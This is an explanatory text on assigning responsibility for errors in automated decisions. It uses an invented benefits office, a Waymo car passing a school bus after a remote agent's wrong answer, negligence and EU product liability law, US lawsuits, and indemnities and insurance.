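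No position holds a reviewer responsible for Nadia's refusal. That leaves the office and the provider, which can both be responsible in different senses. The provider deserves most of the blame because it hid what it knew. The office still owes Nadia the explanation and should pay her first, then recover the money from the provider. Making her wait while the two organisations argue would add to the harm.

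Most positions hold the office responsible for Tom's late fee. The provider's scores were too low just under the threshold, but the office had measured this and could have changed the setting. The reviewer decided correctly and had no control over how long the file had waited.

Ruth's case causes the most disagreement, because R-17 is to blame under the final-decider view, but under several others the blame falls on the people who created the conditions R-17 worked in. The office can test how much those conditions mattered by giving the same file, with the name changed, to ten other reviewers on the same screen. If eight of them refuse it too, replacing R-17 would have changed little, and most of the blame belongs to whoever approved the screen. If none of them refuses it, R-17 bears more of the blame. If about four refuse it, that matches the rate at which the office's reviewers usually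 follow wrong drafts, and R-17 and the office share the blame.

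## Tracing an error and assigning liability

The benefits office doesn't have to settle which theory of responsibility is right before it can deal with a complaint. It can trace the decision in four steps:

1. Rebuild the route from the decision record. The investigator lists each decider that handled the case, what it received, what it answered and which threshold applied that day.
2. Classify the error. Experts establish the right answer, and the office puts the stored case to the next decider in line. If that decider also gets it wrong, a different threshold wouldn't have helped.
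3. Write down what each party knew and could have changed before the decision. Later knowledge doesn't count, because almost any mistake looks foreseeable once it has happened.
4. Assign the explanation, the repair and the payment separately. The organisation that decided about the person explains, and whoever controls the faulty part repairs it. The organisation that the applicant dealt with pays first and can then recover the money from anyone else at fault.

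The repair should include a search for other cases that took the same route, since most people affected by the fault will never complain.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty driverless Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

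The Waymo software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, one of the people who advise the company's cars on request. A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

This looks like a handover failure, but it could be a needless deferral, depending on what the car would have done without an answer. If it would have driven on, the software was right to ask and the agent failed. If it would have stayed where it was, the deferral was needless, because asking turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Waymo could find out by replaying the scene without the agent's reply.

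The question's wording may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions in one, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who couldn't see the lights might also have answered "No". "Signals" is vague too, since a school bus has flashing lights, stop arms and ordinary turn indicators. It would be clearer to ask separately whether the red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer.

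**The agent's view.** According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can normally use live video from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and a rewind function. Investigators have not published what this agent saw or for how long. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation for the error, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the stop arms stayed out for much longer than that.

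Working conditions may matter more. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it measures agents by correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake until the agent has retrained. Measuring handling time gives agents a reason to answer quickly, even when a second look would help.

Waymo's letter also says that the software can reject an agent's suggestion and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. In Austin it accepted the wrong answer, possibly because it checks for collisions and nothing was in the car's way. Driving past the bus was still illegal, and it was dangerous because a child might have stepped out.

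The car had already stopped for the bus, so its own cameras had probably given it some evidence of active signals. With invented numbers, suppose the software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

That is far too high when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce it to about 0.4%.

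### What Waymo knew beforehand

Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, at least eight weeks before the January incident.

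The software made the wrong decision by itself in the recalled behaviour, whereas in January it followed a person's wrong answer. The correction could therefore have worked as intended without preventing the January incident. An auditor who had tested only the cars' own decisions after the update would have missed the weakness in the handover.

Waymo had other warnings. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Austin's school district counted five incidents in November after an earlier update. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Topka, who directed the regulator's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped these operations or planned to.

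By January, Waymo knew that its cars had repeatedly passed school buses. It could have reworded the question, required a second agent to confirm a "No", or kept its cars away from schools at those times. The agent had no control over these choices. School Bus Fleet still blamed human error in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined a cause.

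The NTSB is still investigating and has added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator opened a further inquiry on 6 November. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the recall fixed the problem. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said the correction was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

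Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone noticing the violation. Austin's reports come mainly from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depend on observers (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Its recommendations won't be binding.

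The fourth step is fairly simple here because Waymo developed the software, operates the cars and runs the remote assistance programme. It owes the school district and the regulators an explanation, and it has to fix the question and add the missing check. Nobody was injured, so it owes no compensation for injury. Waymo says its agents give advice while the software stays in charge, but Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of driving isn't the same as performing all of it. Under either description, Waymo is responsible for a system that let one wrong answer send the car past the bus.

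### The Senate inquiry into remote operators

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the agents who remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that none would disclose how often these agents intervene. Only Waymo had agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence but do not need an American one. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident puts that claim in doubt.

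The refusal to disclose interventions is the most serious problem for an auditor. If a company discloses 50 wrong replies, outsiders can't tell whether its agents answered 5,000 questions or five million. Waymo objects that the raw number of requests is misleading because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. Waymo could avoid this by publishing how many answers its agents gave and what share of a random sample were wrong.

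Senator Edward J. Markey planned a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting, according to his office. Rules on location would not have prevented the Austin error, because the agent was in Michigan, and rules on delay probably wouldn't have either. Better reporting might have exposed a pattern of wrong answers earlier.

An outside audit had not prevented the error. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme, including several days at one of its sites, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. By Waymo's description, the audit looked at training, daily operations and whether agents were advising or driving. Agents can still receive an ambiguous question in a programme that passes on all of these points.

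### One refusal with four possible histories

In the invented benefits office, Samir applies for housing benefit on 4 May. The small model refuses his claim the same day with a confidence of 0.93, above its threshold of 0.90. It has treated his winter wages from a ski resort as year-round income. He wins his appeal ten weeks later. By then he has paid 150 euros in interest on a loan to cover his rent.

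The record shows that no other decider saw the claim. When the office runs the stored application through the large model, the model grants the benefit, so this was a missed deferral. If the scores were well calibrated and the office chose its threshold with care, Samir's refusal was one of the errors the office expected. The office still has to explain the refusal and pay what it owes him, but a single error of this kind does not justify changing the system.

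In February a manager at the office lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 to clear a backlog. At 0.95, Samir's claim would have gone to the large model, so the change caused his refusal. On the figures given earlier, it moves 9,000 applications a year to the small model, which gets 630 of them wrong. But it also saves the reviewers about 3,000 files a year, and a long queue harms applicants too, so the decision wasn't necessarily careless. That depends on whether the manager looked at the likely errors first.

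The provider could have done little about this. The office should review the threshold and reopen the small model's refusals since February that scored between 0.90 and 0.95. By mid-July the model has decided about 3,750 applications in that range, around 260 of them wrongly.

**The provider hid poor calibration.** Its own tests had shown that the small model, despite high confidence, wrongly refuses one in five of the seasonal workers whose claims it decides. The provider should correct the confidence scores and warn every customer. Until then, the office should send seasonal workers' claims to the large model. It should also pay Samir at once and recover the cost from the provider.

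The provider's silence doesn't automatically excuse the office. If seasonal workers make up 2% of the small model's cases, a random audit sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 of their cases and reveal about six errors among them, compared with fewer than one at the model's average error rate. An office that checked this group in such a sample would have had warning of the problem without the provider, so it is fair to ask an office that never drew a sample why it didn't.

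**A reviewer had approved the refusal.** Here the office requires a reviewer to sign every refusal by the small model, and allows 40 seconds per case. Samir's claim did reach a person, so the error is a handover failure. Nobody can check several months of wage slips in 40 seconds. Most of the blame belongs to whoever set the time limit, unless the mistake was obvious on the first page. The signature is also weak evidence that a human had a meaningful part in the decision.

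| History | Explanation | Repair | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, carefully chosen threshold | Office | None for a single error | Office |
| Threshold cut to clear a backlog | Office, including the reason for the cut | Office reviews the threshold and reopens affected refusals | Office |
| Provider hid poor calibration | Office, using the provider's test results | Provider corrects the scores; office reroutes the group | Office first, then the provider |
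| Reviewer had 40 seconds | Office, including the time allowed | Office gives reviewers more time and reopens refusals they signed | Office |

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Samir would normally have to prove that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

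$$B < P \times L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. If the small model refuses 14,000 applications a year, giving reviewers ten minutes for each instead of 40 seconds takes about 2,180 extra hours, or 87,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. If this prevents 150 wrong refusals that each do 2,000 euros of harm, it avoids a loss of 300,000 euros. The 40-second limit is careless by this test because the extra review time costs less than the harm it prevents. Courts rarely do this calculation so explicitly, but many weigh the same considerations.

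Proving causation depends heavily on the records. Courts usually ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the error. Samir can show this for the lowered threshold, because the office can rerun his application on the large model. Ruth's case, from the previous section, is weaker because the experiment with hidden drafts implied a 42% chance that her reviewer would have decided correctly without the wrong draft. That is below 50%, so a claim based on the draft alone would fail unless the court divided liability by contribution to risk.

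The duty of care may be an even bigger obstacle in a benefits case. The English Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, that an officer who had refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care in negligence, partly because the law already provided an appeal. In England, Samir would therefore recover his benefit on appeal but probably not his loan interest. Other countries differ, and German law, for example, can make the state pay for an official's culpable breach of duty.

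In the EU, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation may offer a better route. It entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage from a breach of the regulation, such as an automated decision without a legal basis. The organisation that made the decision must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. But a wrong decision isn't automatically a breach, so Samir would still need to identify the rule the office broke.

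### The EU's revised product liability rules

A product liability claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised rules count software as a product and, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes, treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The rules cover only products that go on sale or enter use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new rules. Member states must adopt the new rules in national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.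 A claimant therefore needs to check the national statute as well as the directive.

Samir's main difficulty would be that his losses are purely financial. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination qualifies by itself, so the directive would not cover Samir's missing benefit and loan interest, even if the provider had hidden a serious fault.

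The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The office would not become a manufacturer just by using the small model. It could become one by substantially modifying the model, but changing a threshold that the provider designed to be adjustable probably wouldn't be enough. Where the rules apply, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person because another party contributed to the harm. In a case like Austin, a European manufacturer of a defective car would owe full compensation for an injury even if an outside contractor's agent had helped to cause it.

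The new rules on evidence are the most useful part for anyone injured by an opaque system. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) highlights the duties to disclose evidence and the presumptions of defect. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

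- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

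A provider that concealed its calibration tests would have to hand them over or face a presumption of defect. But this duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. A provider that never tested its scores for seasonal workers has no results to disclose, so customers should require such tests in their purchase contracts.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have given similar help to people suing for negligence, including those suing a deployer. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. A negligence claim against the benefits office therefore still depends on national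 rules of evidence.

### Three American lawsuits

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a provider can be liable for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate. Workday denies this and says that employers control their own hiring decisions.

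In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, Workday could be liable under the same laws as the employers if they had delegated rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the case had not reached trial by early 2026. The agent theory would fit a provider whose small model refuses people on an office's behalf better than it would fit a provider whose model only sorts files.

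In 2023, families of elderly patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used it to override doctors. UnitedHealth replies that the program is a guide and that people make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but kept those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. The case was still in progress in early 2026.

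The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, for every 100,000 refusals there were about 200 appeals, of which at least 180 succeeded. That would prove that at least 0.18% of the refusals were wrong, but it would be very weak evidence about the other 99,800. A random audit sample would be much better evidence for either side.

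In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between the maker of a driver-assistance system and the driver supervising it. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

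The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. More than four fifths of what Tesla owed therefore did not depend on its 33% share. The plaintiffs needed an outside expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a human's serious mistake does not necessarily clear the company that built the system, though it is not a binding precedent.

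### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

The benefits office could ask the provider for an indemnity, a promise to cover the office's losses from errors caused by undisclosed faults in the model. The office would need to check the terms carefully, because providers commonly cap indemnities at a year's fees and exclude losses caused by the customer's own settings.

Suppose the small model decides 1,400 seasonal workers' claims a year and wrongly refuses 280 of them. At 2,000 euros each, the harm is 560,000 euros. If the provider's indemnity is capped at its annual fee of 200,000 euros, 360,000 euros of the harm is uncovered. The office would recover less if the provider could argue that the lower threshold caused some of the refusals. The contract should therefore state which threshold the provider tested, who may change it, and how the parties will divide losses from a fault that both contributed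 to.

Samir is not a party to this contract. If the law gives him a claim against the office, the office can't use the provider's agreement to pay as a reason to reject it. The EU's revised product liability rules also stop manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. An indemnity can change who finally bears the cost, but if the provider goes bankrupt, the office has to pay what it owes applicants without reimbursement.

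Insurance also transfers losses, within the policy's limits. Insurers often exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems the customer knew about before buying cover, and many legal systems restrict insurance against fines. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An office that relies on a language model should ask for written confirmation that its policy covers the model's decisions.

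The exclusion for known problems can discourage audits. If the office finds 260 wrong refusals in March and renews its policy in April, the insurer may decline to cover those errors, while an office that never looked might still be covered. A better policy would require regular random samples, let the office report what it finds without losing cover for past errors, and charge less if it corrects them promptly. The office should still pay the first part of each loss, so it has a financial reason to prevent errors.

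Neither an indemnity nor an insurance policy transfers the office's other duties. The provider can help write the explanation for Samir, but the office has to give it to him. An insurer can pay his loan interest, but it has no authority to grant his benefit, change the threshold or reopen the other refusals.
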